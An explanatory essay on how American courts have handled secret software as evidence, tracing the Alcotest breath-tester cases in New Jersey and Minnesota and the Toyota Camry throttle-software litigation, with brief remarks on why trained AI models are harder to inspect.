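# How courts have handled secret software as evidence, and what that predicts for AI

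## What courts have to decide when software is the evidence

Software comes up in court as a measuring instrument, as part of a product that hurt someone, or as a record-keeping system. Its source code, the human-readable text from which engineers build a program, is often a company secret. So for about twenty years judges, mostly in the United States, have had to rule on software that the opposing side had never examined, using rules of evidence and product liability developed for human witnesses and physical goods.

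Two cases show how much the question can vary. In New Jersey, drivers suspected of drinking blow into a machine called the Alcotest, which prints a report of their blood alcohol concentration. Anyone who drives at 0.08 per cent or above is guilty by that fact alone, so prosecutors can win a conviction with the printout and no testimony about swerving or slurred speech. Twenty drivers challenged the machine, and in *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008) the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled that it was reliable enough to use, on conditions. The other case began in Eufaula, Oklahoma, in September 2007, when a 2005 Toyota Camry ran through an intersection and into an embankment, injuring the driver, Jean Bookout, and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Bookout and Schwarz's family blamed the electronic throttle. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury hits Toyota with $3-million verdict in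 sudden acceleration death case* (2013), theirs was the first jury to accept that argument against Toyota, which had won three earlier trials.

Both disputes depended on whether a hidden program had worked properly. In New Jersey the state had to show that it had, while in Oklahoma the victims had to show that it had not. If nobody can inspect the program, that should in principle count against the state in New Jersey and against the victims in Oklahoma.

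### Who has to prove what

When software produces the evidence against someone, the prosecution has to satisfy the judge that the method is sound before the result can be admitted. New Jersey's court required the state to "clearly establish" this. The prosecution then has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and what that involves depends on how the legislature defines the offence. Under a New Jersey statute of 1951, a blood-alcohol reading of 0.15 per cent raised a presumption that the driver was drunk, which the driver could dispute. In 1983 the legislature made a reading of 0.10 per cent an offence in itself, and in 2003 it lowered the figure to 0.08. Since 1983 it has done a driver little good to prove that he was steady on his feet, so he has to challenge the reading and therefore the machine.

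When software is the alleged cause of harm, the injured person usually sues the maker and has to show that the claim is more likely true than not (the "preponderance of the evidence" standard). One common claim is design defect, a flaw in the design that is present in every unit sold and makes the product unreasonably dangerous. Some states judge danger by what an ordinary buyer would expect, others by whether a safer design was practicable. Another claim is negligence, which concerns whether the maker took reasonable care in writing and testing the program, and a maker that did so can still sell a defective design. For either claim, the plaintiff must also prove that the flaw caused the injury. This is hard with software because a program that misbehaves for a second leaves no broken part to examine.

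In the Camry case, the plaintiffs argued that the throttle software was defectively designed and fell short of industry standards, according to the law firm Beasley Allen's *Toyota Sudden Unintended Acceleration lawsuit ends in landmark verdict*. The District Court of Oklahoma County's *Verdict Form* for the Schwarz claim shows that the jurors found for the family on product liability. They also found "reckless disregard" of the plaintiffs' rights, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, but not malice. The finding of reckless disregard made punitive damages possible, but Toyota settled before the jury could set them, according to Insurance Journal's *Toyota Settles Acceleration Case After $3 Million Verdict* (2013).

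Software can also serve as a record of what happened: a phone's contents, a vehicle's GPS track, a bank's transaction log. Either side may offer such a record, in a civil or a criminal case, and whoever offers it must authenticate it by giving enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what that party says it is. This is a low bar, and meeting it does not establish accuracy, since a genuine log can be wrong. Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9) blurs this distinction by letting a party authenticate an item by showing that the system behind it "produces an accurate result". The essay *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* reports a search of federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026 that found only nineteen discussing authentication under this rule. In only two of them had the party offering the record actually relied on it. Courts do sometimes reject a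 record for lack of evidence about accuracy. A court in Mississippi held that a UPS truck's movement data was not self-authenticating, because the certificates that came with it did not address the system's accuracy. English courts, by contrast, long presumed that a computer had worked properly unless there was evidence that it had not.

One program can fill more than one of these roles. A car's computer may be the alleged cause of a crash and also hold the only log of it. The company on trial then controls both that computer and much of the evidence.

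### Frye, Daubert and Rule 702

Jurors cannot judge a fuel cell or a throttle program without help, so experts explain them. Before an expert testifies, the judge decides whether the jury may hear the testimony. American courts use two main tests to make that decision.

The older test comes from *Frye*, a 1923 decision about a forerunner of the lie detector. The judge asks whether the method is generally accepted in its field. In *People v. McKown*, a case about a roadside eye test for drunkenness, the Illinois Supreme Court noted that the *Frye* test applies only to new methods. Acceptance need not be unanimous, and the New Jersey court repeated in *Chun* that a possibility of error does not disqualify a device. With secret software, though, it is unclear what the field has accepted. Toxicologists may agree that infrared light can measure alcohol in breath even if none of them has read the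 program that turns the light signal into a number.

Federal courts use the test from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a Supreme Court decision of 1993, now applied through Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The judge has to look at the method itself. The official notes in the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023) list the five factors that the Supreme Court suggested:

1. whether the technique can be tested, or has been;
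2. whether it has gone through peer review and publication;
3. its known or potential rate of error;
4. whether standards and controls govern its use;
5. whether the scientific community generally accepts it.

The fifth factor is Frye's entire test. The list is neither complete nor binding. In *Kumho Tire* (1999), the Supreme Court extended the judge's duty to all expert testimony, including testimony from engineers and therefore from software experts.

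Rule 702 has four requirements. The expert's knowledge must help the jury, the testimony must rest on sufficient facts or data, the methods must be reliable, and the opinion must reflect a reliable application of them to the case. An amendment in force since December 2023 added that the party offering the expert must show the judge that all this is "more likely than not" true. That was already the law, but many courts had left the jury to decide whether the expert had enough data and had applied the method properly. The committee that drafts the rules called those rulings incorrect. Forensic evidence was part of the background to the amendment. The committee's reporter recalls in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* that Eric Lander, co-chair of a presidential science council's project, asked whether the committee could "change a comma" in the rule as an excuse for a long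 note on forensic reliability. The committee could not do that, but in its note to the eventual amendment it told forensic experts to avoid claims of absolute certainty where their method is subjective, and told judges to get an estimate of the error rate where possible.

State courts choose their own test, and some use both. NCJI's *State-by-State Compendium Standards of Evidence* (2024) lists Alabama as a Daubert state with exceptions, including one for adults charged with less than a felony. Frye, the older test, most likely still applies to those charges, so it may govern an ordinary drunk-driving case.

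### Admitting evidence and believing it

When a judge admits an expert's testimony, the judge is deciding that the jury may hear it, not that it is right. The notes to Rule 702 describe reliability as a lower standard than correctness, and two experts who contradict each other can both meet it. The opponent can then cross-examine the expert and present contrary evidence, and the jury decides how much weight to give each witness. The same applies to a machine's output. In a later appeal, published by New Jersey Courts, a driver complained that the trial judges had convicted him on a police officer's observations even though the Alcotest had read 0.000 per cent.

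A judge's ruling on whether to admit an expert can decide a civil case outright. In *Engilis v. Monsanto Company* (2025), where the plaintiffs blamed the company's product for a cancer, the Ninth Circuit held that there is no presumption in favour of admitting an expert. The plaintiffs' expert had not reliably ruled out obesity as the cause. Without him they had no admissible evidence on causation, so the trial court gave judgment to Monsanto without a trial (Product Law Perspective, 2025). An expert who blames a car's throttle software must likewise reliably rule out other causes, such as the driver pressing the wrong pedal. *From Credibility to Admissibility*, by the law firm Winston & Strawn, uses another 2025 case, against the appliance maker SharkNinja, to advise manufacturers to challenge experts who have not tested the product under relevant conditions or cannot support an alternative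 design.

### Getting to see the program

All of this assumes that an expert has something to examine. Discovery is the stage before trial when each side can demand relevant documents and data from the other. It is broad in civil suits, but criminal defendants generally have narrower rights and may first have to show why the material matters. In May 2008, during a long dispute over breath testers, the Minnesota Court of Appeals denied drivers the source code because they had not shown that it "may relate to their guilt or innocence", according to the blog post *More on Access to Alcohol Breath Tester Source Code* (2009). That is hard to show without having read the code. Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues argue in *Seeking the Source* that criminal defendants have a constitutional right to it.

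Makers answer that disclosure would hand their work to competitors, and may invoke the trade-secret privilege, which lets them withhold valuable secrets unless a court overrides it. The usual compromise is a protective order, under which the judge lets the other side's lawyers and experts see the confidential material on stated conditions and use it only for the case. This works smoothly when the maker is a party to the suit. In *State v. Chun*, Draeger Safety Diagnostics, the manufacturer of the Alcotest, was not a party at first and refused to disclose the source code on any terms. In 2007, once Draeger had joined the case, the New Jersey Supreme Court sent the matter back so that the defendants could have the code analysed at their own expense.

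### Reading the code and testing the machine

An algorithm is a procedure that can be stated in ordinary words, and source code is one attempt to write it down for a computer. The Alcotest's algorithm averaged its first two infrared readings of a breath, then averaged the result with each new reading, so the last reading carried half the weight, the one before it a quarter, and so on back. The defendants called this unsound, but the court thought it sensible because the last air out comes from deepest in the lungs. That argument requires only an accurate description of the algorithm, not the source code. The source code matters for a separate question, whether the program does what the description says. The version matters too. Engineers compile source code into object code, the machine language that the computer runs, as Software Litigation Consulting explains for lawyers, and a reviewer's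 findings hold for a given machine only if its object code matches the source code reviewed. The New Jersey court ordered that future Alcotest reports print the version of the firmware, the software stored in the device.

An expert can check the software in two ways. In source-code review, the expert reads the code and may run parts of it. In black-box testing, the expert gives the machine inputs with known correct answers, such as alcohol solutions of measured strength, and compares its outputs with those answers. Black-box testing produces an error rate, which courts consider under Daubert's third factor, and it can catch any fault that affects ordinary use, whatever the cause.

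Testing is much weaker on rare faults. If a fault strikes one test in ten thousand, a thousand tests have about a 90 per cent chance of missing it. Some faults never appear in ordinary tests, however many are run. The Alcotest took two breath samples and measured each by infrared light and by a fuel cell, giving four readings. If the readings disagreed too much, it required a third sample, which made six, but the programmer had reserved memory for only four. The extra values corrupted the second fuel-cell reading, and if that was the lowest, the machine skipped it and reported the next lowest. For example, if the three samples gave 0.110 and 0.112, then 0.081 and 0.079, then 0.083 and 0.082, the machine should take 0.079, cut it to two decimals and print 0.07, under the limit. Instead it would print 0.08, enough for a conviction. A tester who runs a thousand samples of one known solution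 gets readings that agree, so the machine never requires a third sample and the fault doesn't appear. The court estimated that as many as five per cent of drivers might ordinarily need a third sample. Draeger's own expert identified the error during the code review.

Experts can miss things when they review source code. Another Alcotest routine adjusted the fuel-cell readings upward to compensate for ageing, and the independent experts who evaluated the code for each side both missed it. The court learned of it from Draeger's programmer. The judges were not concerned, reasoning that a machine with a fundamental defect could not have measured known solutions correctly. That reasoning is fair for a defect that affects every test, but the same kind of testing had failed to reveal the memory error. Reviewers may also find many flaws that have little bearing on the results. The defence expert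 reported thousands of programming errors, and the court dismissed nearly all of them as matters of style or theory, since only the memory error could be shown to put a wrong result on the printout. Review can establish that a program could fail in a certain way, but showing that it did so on a given night usually takes other evidence, such as a log or a test that reproduces the conditions.

A learned policy, a rule for choosing actions that a machine acquires by training, upsets this division of labour. Engineers write source code for such a system, but most of it describes how to multiply and add long lists of numbers, and it could be identical for a network that drives well and one that drives badly. The difference is in the weights, often billions of numbers set by training rather than individually by a programmer. Draeger's programmer could point to his mistake, admit it, and supply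 a formula for correcting past reports. Nobody can yet read the weights of a large driving network and find where it decides to brake for a pedestrian. Black-box testing still works, but the tester has no written branches, like the one for a third breath sample, to suggest which awkward cases to try. If someone has preserved the weights and the recorded inputs of an incident, an expert can also try a replay by running the system again on those inputs, then changing one thing to see whether it acts differently.

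## Breath-test machines and the first court-ordered code reviews, 2005–2025

By the early 2000s, New Jersey's old breathalyzers were failing and replacement parts had run out. The state chose the Alcotest 7110 to replace them, tested it in Pennsauken, and was using it in seventeen of its twenty-one counties by 2008. The old test had depended a good deal on the officer who ran it. On the Alcotest, the officer typed in the driver's details, read out an instruction and followed prompts on a screen, and the software ran the rest of the test. A printed result of 0.08 was enough to convict.

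### How the Alcotest gets from breath to blood

New Jersey's statute sets the limit as a concentration of alcohol in blood, but the machine measures alcohol in breath. Alcohol passes from the blood into the air deep in the lungs, and the conversion assumes that blood holds 2,100 times as much alcohol as the same volume of breath. The limit of 0.08 grams in 100 millilitres of blood therefore corresponds to 0.08 grams in 210 litres of breath. A driver at the limit who blows the minimum 1.5 litres gives the machine little more than half a milligram of alcohol. The true ratio varies between people, and for a few the machine will overstate blood alcohol. The New Jersey Supreme Court accepted 2,100 in *Chun* because it understates blood alcohol for the vast majority.

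The officer first watches the driver for twenty minutes so that any alcohol in the mouth can clear. The machine samples the air in the room, then runs a control test on vapour from a solution of known strength, 0.10. If the control result is not between 0.095 and 0.105, the test stops. The driver then blows for at least 4.5 seconds, until the infrared reading levels off. One sensor measures how much infrared light the alcohol absorbs. A fuel cell oxidises a small part of the same sample and measures the resulting current. Two minutes later the driver blows again.

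The software prints the lowest of the four readings, truncated to two decimal places. For a driver near the limit, the way the program averages, adjusts and selects its numbers can change the verdict, even if it shifts a reading by only a thousandth of a percentage point.

### Draeger's refusal and the order for review

The drivers' cases were consolidated in October 2005, according to *Alcotest Breath Machine* (2019), a reprint of the findings on the machine. The Supreme Court then took over the dispute and appointed a retired appeal judge, Michael Patrick King, as special master to hear the evidence and report back. King proposed a standard protective order for the source code and invited Draeger to join the case. Draeger declined and withheld the code. King concluded that he could hold the refusal against the machine (an adverse inference), but he went ahead without the code. After four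 months of hearings, with eleven witnesses for the state and two experts for the drivers, he reported in February 2007 that the Alcotest was reliable.

All the tests behind that report were black-box tests. The court saw "rather considerable force" in the argument that, if a machine keeps measuring known samples correctly, how it does so matters little. It still wanted the drivers to have their analysis because their constitutional rights were at stake. Draeger had by now joined the case, so it was subject to the court's orders.

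In April 2007 the New Jersey Supreme Court ordered a single independent software house, acceptable to both sides, to report within ninety days on whether the firmware reliably analysed, recorded and reported breath results. The two sides could not agree on a firm, and King said he was not well equipped to choose one for them. The court then let each side name and pay for its own firm. The two experts disagreed, and ten more days of testimony followed.

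### What the two firms reported

The drivers hired Base One Technologies to review the Alcotest's source code, and Draeger hired SysTest Labs. Evan Levow's *Summary of the Software House Findings for the Source Code* describes both reports, but it is a partisan account because Levow was one of the drivers' lawyers. Base One counted 19,400 potential errors, said the code would fail American industry standards, and recommended taking the Alcotest out of use until someone had reviewed it against such a standard. SysTest agreed that the code was poorly organised, which it blamed on the many revisions, but found no sign that the programmers intended to misreport results. According to Levow, SysTest had looked only for malicious code and had not checked whether the program worked.

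Base One's list included both real design weaknesses and doubtful claims. The machine displayed an error only after 32 out-of-range airflow readings in a row, so a sensor that gave one good reading after every 31 bad ones could go unreported indefinitely. But Base One's claim that the infrared result could take only eight values is hard to reconcile with a machine that printed readings to three decimal places and had to measure a 0.10 solution to within 0.005 before every test.

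The dispute over averaging shows how easily people can misread code. The Alcotest measures infrared absorption every 8.192 milliseconds and computes a reading every quarter of a second, so a breath of the minimum 4.5 seconds gives eighteen readings. The weights halve at each step back, so the last second of the breath accounts for 15/16 of the result and the first reading for 1 part in 131,072. Levow's summary nevertheless gives the first reading more weight than the later ones, and Bellovin and colleagues repeat the mistake. The drivers had a better objection, which was that the method gives a higher figure than a plain average because alcohol concentration rises as a person exhales. On the court's deep-lung reasoning, however, the higher figure is also the more accurate one.

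The fuel-cell adjustment that both firms missed emerged near the end of testimony by Draeger's programmer, Brian Shaffer. As a fuel cell ages, it produces the same total current more slowly, and the machine stops measuring before all of it has arrived, so an old cell reads low. When the control test showed this drift, the software raised the driver's fuel-cell reading by up to a quarter of the gap between that reading and the infrared one. For example, if the infrared reading is 0.084 and the fuel-cell reading is 0.079, the correction can add up to 0.00125, a quarter of the 0.005 gap, and the printed result can go from 0.07 to 0.08.

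The court was confident that such a small correction would not cause an innocent person to be convicted, since the uncorrected reading was too low. That is reasonable as long as the fuel cell has aged and the correction is not too large. But the routine meant that the two readings were not fully independent. Draeger had advertised their independence, and several witnesses had relied on it when they called the machine reliable. The court acknowledged that the routine undercut Draeger's marketing but still accepted the evidence that the machine was reliable.

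### The tolerance setting

The drivers discovered one of the most consequential faults without the source code. The software compares the results of two breaths and requests a third if they are too far apart, because a large difference may mean something is wrong with the machine or the test. New Jersey had long required the two results to be within 0.01 of each other. In 2003, in an earlier case about the Alcotest, a trial judge accidentally doubled the permitted range when describing it. Thomas Brettell, who directed the State Police forensic laboratory, knew the judge's statement was mathematically wrong. The state had Draeger reprogram the machine to use the wider range anyway, partly because critics had complained about how often the Alcotest demanded a third breath.

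The court restored the narrower range and worked two examples. In the first, the infrared and fuel-cell readings are 0.100 and 0.101 for one breath, then 0.104 and 0.103 for the next, so the mean is 0.102. Every reading must fall within 5 per cent of the mean or within 0.005 of it, whichever is wider. Here 5 per cent is slightly wider and gives a range from 0.0969 to 0.1071. All four readings fall within it, so the test is valid.

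In the second example the readings are 0.089, 0.080, 0.091 and 0.084. Their mean is 0.086, so the accepted range is 0.081 to 0.091. The 0.080 reading falls outside it, so the report cannot prove the offence. Under the doubled tolerance the range would have been 0.076 to 0.096, and the machine would have accepted all four readings and printed 0.08.

The wider setting also hid the memory error, which appeared only in tests with a third breath. Those tests had almost disappeared in Middlesex County, where the drivers' cases arose. Shaffer knew how to fix the error but had held off while the case was pending.

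### Why the court admitted the results

The court treated past and future tests separately. For tests already done, prosecutors had to recalculate each result on a worksheet and give the judge the figures. Two-breath tests outside the proper tolerance became inadmissible as proof of the offence. Three-breath tests needed a longer worksheet, because picking the lowest number is not enough to correct the memory error. In the court's example, the readings are 0.030 and 0.031 for the first breath, 0.085 and 0.088 for the second, and 0.091 and 0.092 for the third. The first breath is excluded because it is out of line with the other two, so the correct result is 0.08.

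For future tests, the court ordered new firmware with the correct tolerance and without the memory error. It also made Draeger re-enable a function that shuts the machine down after a catastrophic error. Only the manufacturer could change the software, and the state had to give the public and the bar specific notice of each proposed change. Police had to recalibrate the machines every six months instead of once a year, and Draeger had to offer defence lawyers and their experts training at a reasonable price. The court refused to impose a programming standard, or to appoint an independent firm to check later versions, which the parties had asked for.

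The court admitted the results for several reasons. The machine had measured known solutions correctly. The memory error affected only the final selection, and the individual readings on the printout were sound, so a judge could recompute the answer from them. The court was also confident that the exhaustive review had found the code's errors.

Its last reason concerned the Sixth Amendment, which gives the accused the right to confront the witnesses against them. The court conceded that the printout might be "the modern day, functional equivalent of testimony" from a machine that nobody can cross-examine. But it held that the right did not cover the printout, because the machine reports a present measurement, the officer cannot influence the figure, and the machine has no aim of convicting anyone. As other safeguards, drivers could question the officer and would receive the calibration records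 from the state. Above all, the court pointed to its own long inquiry, in which lawyers had questioned the people who knew the software. A driver arrested years later would depend on questions that other people's lawyers had asked in 2007, about a version of the software that the court had ordered the state to replace.

Courts in other states did not have to accept the inquiry in *Chun*. A Massachusetts trial judge relied on *Chun* and a statute admitting breath tests to deny drivers a hearing on the Alcotest 7110. The state's highest court rejected that approach in 2015, as *Commonwealth v. Ananias* recounts.

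### Minnesota and the code the state said it did not have

Minnesota police used the Intoxilyzer 5000EN, made by CMI of Kentucky, in about 24,000 of the state's 38,699 impaired-driving incidents in 2007, according to MPR News' *Breathalyzer maker agrees to give state access to code* (2009). Dale Underdahl, a driver, asked for the machine's source code in 2006, in a civil case over his test. The state replied that it did not possess the code and, under copyright law, did not own all of it, an argument set out in *Intoxilyzers*, on the website of Lori Swanson, then the state's attorney general. In 2007 the state's Supreme Court declined to block an order to disclose the code.

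In *State of Minnesota vs. Dale Lee Underdahl* (2009), the Minnesota Supreme Court ruled on requests for a breath-test machine's source code from two drivers facing criminal charges, Underdahl and Timothy Brunner. Underdahl, who had tested at 0.23, argued only that he could not challenge the result without challenging the testing method. Brunner, who had tested at 0.18, filed a memorandum and nine exhibits. They included testimony by David Wagner, a computer scientist at Berkeley, on how source code had exposed defects in voting machines, and a report on the Alcotest written for the drivers in *Chun*. The court upheld the disclosure order for Brunner and overturned Underdahl's. It required a defendant to make some plausible showing that the code would be material and would help the defence. This requirement came up again in *State v. Pickett*, a New Jersey dispute over DNA-matching software.

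Brunner got access to the code by showing what people had found in other machines, not a fault in the Intoxilyzer itself. This helps defendants, who cannot say what is wrong with a program before reading it, but it favours those whose lawyers know where to look. Once one lawyer had assembled the papers, others could do much the same. In June 2009 the Minnesota Court of Appeals accepted an affidavit on how the code affected testing and an expert's letter about two inconsistent data reports from a single test. Judges eventually granted requests for the code in more than 4,200 cases.

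The Minnesota Supreme Court let stand the trial judges' finding that the code was in the state's possession or control, because of the terms on which the state had sought the machines. When Minnesota invited bids for a new breath tester, it asserted ownership of copyrighted material, as eDiscovery Law's *State v. Underdahl, 767 N.W.2d 677 (Minn. 2009)* notes. The state remained responsible for the files even though it left them with the vendor. The ruling would be less help to a defendant in a state that had bought machines without securing any rights in the software.

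The trial judges had also set a penalty for withholding the code. If the state did not produce it within thirty days, it would lose the breath result and the charge that depended on the alcohol figure. The Star Tribune's *Legal basis of breath test challenged* (2009) reported that prosecutors were worried about thousands of cases, while the state insisted that it did not have the code. About a month later, CMI agreed to a settlement that would open the code to analysis if a federal judge approved. Drivers also won rulings in Florida. Bellovin and colleagues cite trial-court decisions there from 2008, 2009 and 2014 for the view that denying defendants the code is unconstitutional. They also cite a Minnesota appeals decision, but it went against the drivers.

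### What the Minnesota review found

Judge Jerome Abrams heard the Minnesota challenges together in December 2010. The drivers had hired Computer Forensic Services to analyse the code, which filled 1,113 printed pages. The firm concluded that the machines gave valid measurements and worked as designed. The drivers continued their challenge with other experts. The Minnesota Supreme Court's *In Re: Source Code Evidentiary Hearings* (2012) describes their evidence in detail.

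Timothy Black, an engineer who had spent six and a half hours with the code in Kentucky, said that its self-test did not detect an unplugged heater and that its check for radio interference responded only to frequencies of 148 to 156 megahertz, while mobile phones operate at around 900. Karl Schubert, who had worked on the Computer Forensic Services review, testified for the drivers that the machine reported no margin of error, which he put at 10 per cent for a reading of 0.08. On that figure, a driver who tests at exactly the limit could have a true level of 0.072. This objection applies to any instrument used near a legal limit, however good its code. The state's three experts answered that the alleged defects in self-testing and interference detection did not make the readings wrong.

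Abrams sided with the state on the numerical readings but found that one version of the software sometimes labelled an adequate breath "deficient", depending on how hard the driver blew. That label can make a genuine attempt look like a refusal. The state's experts said the mislabelling happened only when someone blew extremely hard. Abrams ruled such reports unreliable unless other evidence showed that the software had not caused them. The Supreme Court affirmed all his rulings in 2012, with three justices dissenting. Denning (2013) wrote in *Breath Tests* that the state "mostly won".

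The Supreme Court also upheld an order that stopped drivers from raising the alleged code defects at their own trials if the machine had reported a number. A jury would normally hear such criticisms, but the judge's finding that the machine was reliable kept them out. The state had to prove reliability only on the balance of probabilities. The majority thought the drivers had ample opportunity to make their case at the hearing. The order avoided repeating a two-week dispute between experts in thousands of trials, but it also meant that jurors, who had to be sure beyond reasonable doubt, would not hear engineers' reasons for doubting the machine.

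### A fault in calibration

In *Chun* and in Minnesota, the courts relied on the machines' performance on known samples. That reasoning holds only if someone has checked the samples and the equipment properly. *New Jersey v. Cassidy* (2018) concerned a man named Dennis, whose job was to calibrate Alcotest machines and who allegedly falsified records of that work. Eileen Cassidy, who had pleaded guilty solely because of an Alcotest result, asked to withdraw her plea when she learned that her test was among those in doubt.

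Calibration uses a heated solution that gives off alcohol vapour. If the solution is cooler than the technician believes, it gives off less alcohol than expected, and a machine adjusted to it will read too high afterwards. New Jersey's procedure therefore required a check with a digital thermometer whose accuracy could be traced to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency. Dennis was accused of skipping that check. A special master found that skipping it undermined the Alcotest's reliability, and that the state had not proved otherwise by clear and convincing evidence. The New Jersey Supreme Court adopted his findings and held the affected results, which came from 20,667 people, inadmissible.

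No review of the source code would have found this. The safeguard that applied was the paperwork, and the New Jersey Supreme Court had not been strict about it in 2008. The court had called the thermometer records "tests of tests", too remote to put before a judge routinely, although prosecutors still had to give them to the defence. It had also said that nothing suggested the people preparing such records could manipulate them. In 2022, years after *Cassidy*, the court appointed another judge to establish which counties Dennis's conduct had affected and what drivers had been told.

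### The challenge to the Alcotest 9510

New Jersey later replaced the 7110 with the Alcotest 9510, and this time the state itself sought a statewide ruling. In January 2023 prosecutors asked the state Supreme Court to take up nine drunk-driving cases in which the defendants disputed the new machine's reliability. In May the court took the case against Colleen Cunningham, appointed Judge Richard Geiger to hear the evidence, and put some other cases involving the 9510 on hold.

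The reliability hearings never got going, because the parties spent more than two years arguing over who would pay for Cunningham's experts. New Jersey Courts' *Supreme Court Lifts Limited Stay of DWI Matters* (2025) describes the dispute. Cunningham argued that she was the named party "by mere happenstance" in a case the state had chosen to make general, and should not have to pay for it alone. Geiger agreed and ordered the state to pay. The state objected that it would then have a say in which experts its opponent hired, and that Cunningham would have needed experts for her own challenge anyway. The Supreme Court overturned Geiger's order in October 2023. Cunningham applied to the public defender's office, which found her ineligible. In July 2025 the court agreed to make the state pay for daily transcripts, but again not for experts.

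Cunningham then asked to withdraw her challenge. None of the other eight drivers had asked the court to take their cases. Lawyers suggested continuing without a named defendant, having the court hire experts, or bringing the other drivers back in, but the court thought these options were unworkable and slow. On 19 December 2025 it dismissed the case because no one before it still disputed the machine's reliability, and it let the stayed prosecutions go ahead. It made no finding on whether the 9510 is reliable. Drivers may still challenge the machine in their own cases, but those who, like Cunningham, do not qualify for the public defender's help will have to pay for the experts.

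## Toyota's throttle software before a jury, 2010–2014

In older cars, a cable connects the accelerator pedal to the throttle, the valve that controls how much air reaches the engine. Starting with the 2002 model year, Toyota replaced the Camry's cable with sensors that measured the pedal's position, a program in the engine's computer that calculated how far to open the throttle, and a motor that opened it. Some owners complained that their cars had accelerated when they weren't pressing the pedal, and many of them also said the brakes had not stopped the car.

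The complaints drew national attention after August 2009, when a Lexus sedan carrying Mark Saylor, an off-duty highway patrol officer, and three others reached more than 100 miles an hour near San Diego. A passenger was on the phone to the emergency services, and all four people died. Investigators blamed a floor mat from another Lexus that had trapped the accelerator pedal. In 2009 and 2010 Toyota recalled nearly eight million vehicles in the United States because of floor mats that could trap the pedal and pedals that could stick. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon computer engineer who testified against Toyota in the Oklahoma case, notes in *A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety* (2014) that neither recall covered the car in that case, a 2005 Camry.

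In February 2010 members of Congress asked whether the electronics might be at fault. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, asked NASA's engineers to find out.

### The NASA review

According to NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011), owners of all makes of car filed 426,911 complaints with the regulator between 2000 and 2010. Reviewers classed 9,698 of them as unintended acceleration, including 3,054 about Toyotas. Such reports typically run at about one a year for every 100,000 vehicles. NASA found that complaints rose when the subject was in the news, but it found no consistent rise when Toyota introduced the electronic throttle.

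The engineers had unrestricted access to Toyota's drawings and source code, and to six cars whose owners had complained. They concentrated on the 2005 Camry. They ran automated tools over more than 280,000 lines of code, built models of the main throttle functions, and checked the models on a test bench with a real pedal, engine computer and throttle. They also exposed the six cars to electromagnetic interference well above certification levels. Some engines slowed or stalled, but none sped up.

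NASA identified two ways the electronics could in theory open the throttle without leaving a fault code in the car's memory. One required two electrical faults in the pedal sensors, each within a narrow range of resistance, which together would imitate a pressed pedal. The engineers found one such fault in a pedal from a complainant's car, where a tin whisker (a hair-like crystal that can grow on tin-plated parts) had connected the two sensor outputs. But if such faults were common, many cars should have come in for repair with pedal fault codes, and the warranty records did not show that. The other required the main processor to malfunction in a way that opened the throttle, kept fuel and ignition working, and left no code. The engineers searched the software for a path that would do this and found none.

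NASA concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause, but added that its failure to find proof "does not mean it could not occur". Ray LaHood, the transportation secretary, was less careful, saying "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas" in a statement still on the department's website (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2019).

NASA's study also had limits that mattered later. It did not assess how Toyota managed software safety. Its code analysis covered the main processor but not the program in the monitor, a second chip meant to catch the main processor's errors. It relied on Toyota for some facts about the hardware. NASA noted that the 2005 Camry's crash recorder stored nothing from before an impact, and that nobody had a tool for recovering the state of the software after an incident.

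### Eighteen months in a secure room

Lawyers suing Toyota hired Michael Barr, a consultant on embedded software, the programs inside devices such as pacemakers and cars. Barr (2013), in *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration*, says he led a team of seven engineers from January 2012, working under confidentiality agreements in a secure room in Maryland. Guards made sure nobody carried paper in or out or wore a belt or watch. The slides he showed the Oklahoma jury, Barr's *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, put the time spent with the code at about eighteen months.

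The team did several things that NASA had not had time for. It read the internals of the operating system, calculated the most memory the software might need, ran parts of the code in a simulator, and used real Camrys to test the faults it found. It also read the program in the monitor chip, which came from Toyota's supplier Denso. A Toyota witness named Ishii said in a deposition that the company did no design review of that program because it did not receive the source code.

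Barr presented the results in an April 2013 report of more than 800 pages. The report has not been released outside the court system, so outsiders know the findings mainly from his testimony and slides. The published versions of these hide some names, including that of the program's most important part, which appears as "Task X".

Few litigants could pay for a review like this, and a driver challenging a single breath test had no comparable funding. Toyota settled its customers' class action over economic losses for $1.6 billion in December 2012, while denying the claims. By Barr's count, about 500 injury cases were still open in late 2013. The litigation involved enough money to keep seven engineers at work for a year and a half.

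### Dead tasks and corrupted memory

An engine computer has to do many jobs within the same few milliseconds, so engineers divide its software into small programs called tasks, and an operating system switches the processor between them. The 2005 Camry had 24 tasks. Several fired the spark plugs, one drove the throttle motor, and Task X calculated how far the throttle should open. For each task, the operating system keeps one bit in memory, set to 1 if the task should run and 0 if it should not. If a 1 becomes a 0 by accident, the operating system stops running that task, which engineers call task death. The other tasks continue, so the engine may keep running. Barr compared it to a phone on which most apps work but every call goes to voicemail until the owner restarts it.

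A value in memory can change by accident because radiation flips a bit in the chip, or because a bug makes one part of the program overwrite memory that belongs to another. Koopman roughly estimated how often hardware faults alone would be dangerous. At the favourable end of the published range, a chip has a fault about once every 100,000 hours. If 2 per cent of faults are dangerous, that makes 0.2 dangerous faults per million hours. Toyota built about 430,000 Camrys a year, and an American car runs for about an hour a day, so one year's production would run for about 157 million hours annually and have about 31 dangerous faults in that time, or one every 11.6 days.

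This makes it very likely that such faults occur somewhere in the fleet, but it is weak evidence that one occurred in any particular car. The estimate is about seven dangerous faults a year per 100,000 Camrys, while owners report about one case of unintended acceleration per 100,000 vehicles, from all causes. Even allowing for owners who never complain, most of these faults must have some other effect, or none that a driver notices.

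Designers protect important values by storing them twice and comparing the copies, which is called mirroring. Some memory chips can also detect and correct flipped bits. NASA credited the Camry with both protections. Barr found that the 2005 Camry's main processor had no error-correcting memory, although Toyota had told NASA that it did. He also found that Toyota had mirrored many values, but not the target throttle angle or the operating system's own records, including the bits that keep tasks alive. The rest of the software cannot distinguish an accidental change in the target angle from a driver pressing the pedal.

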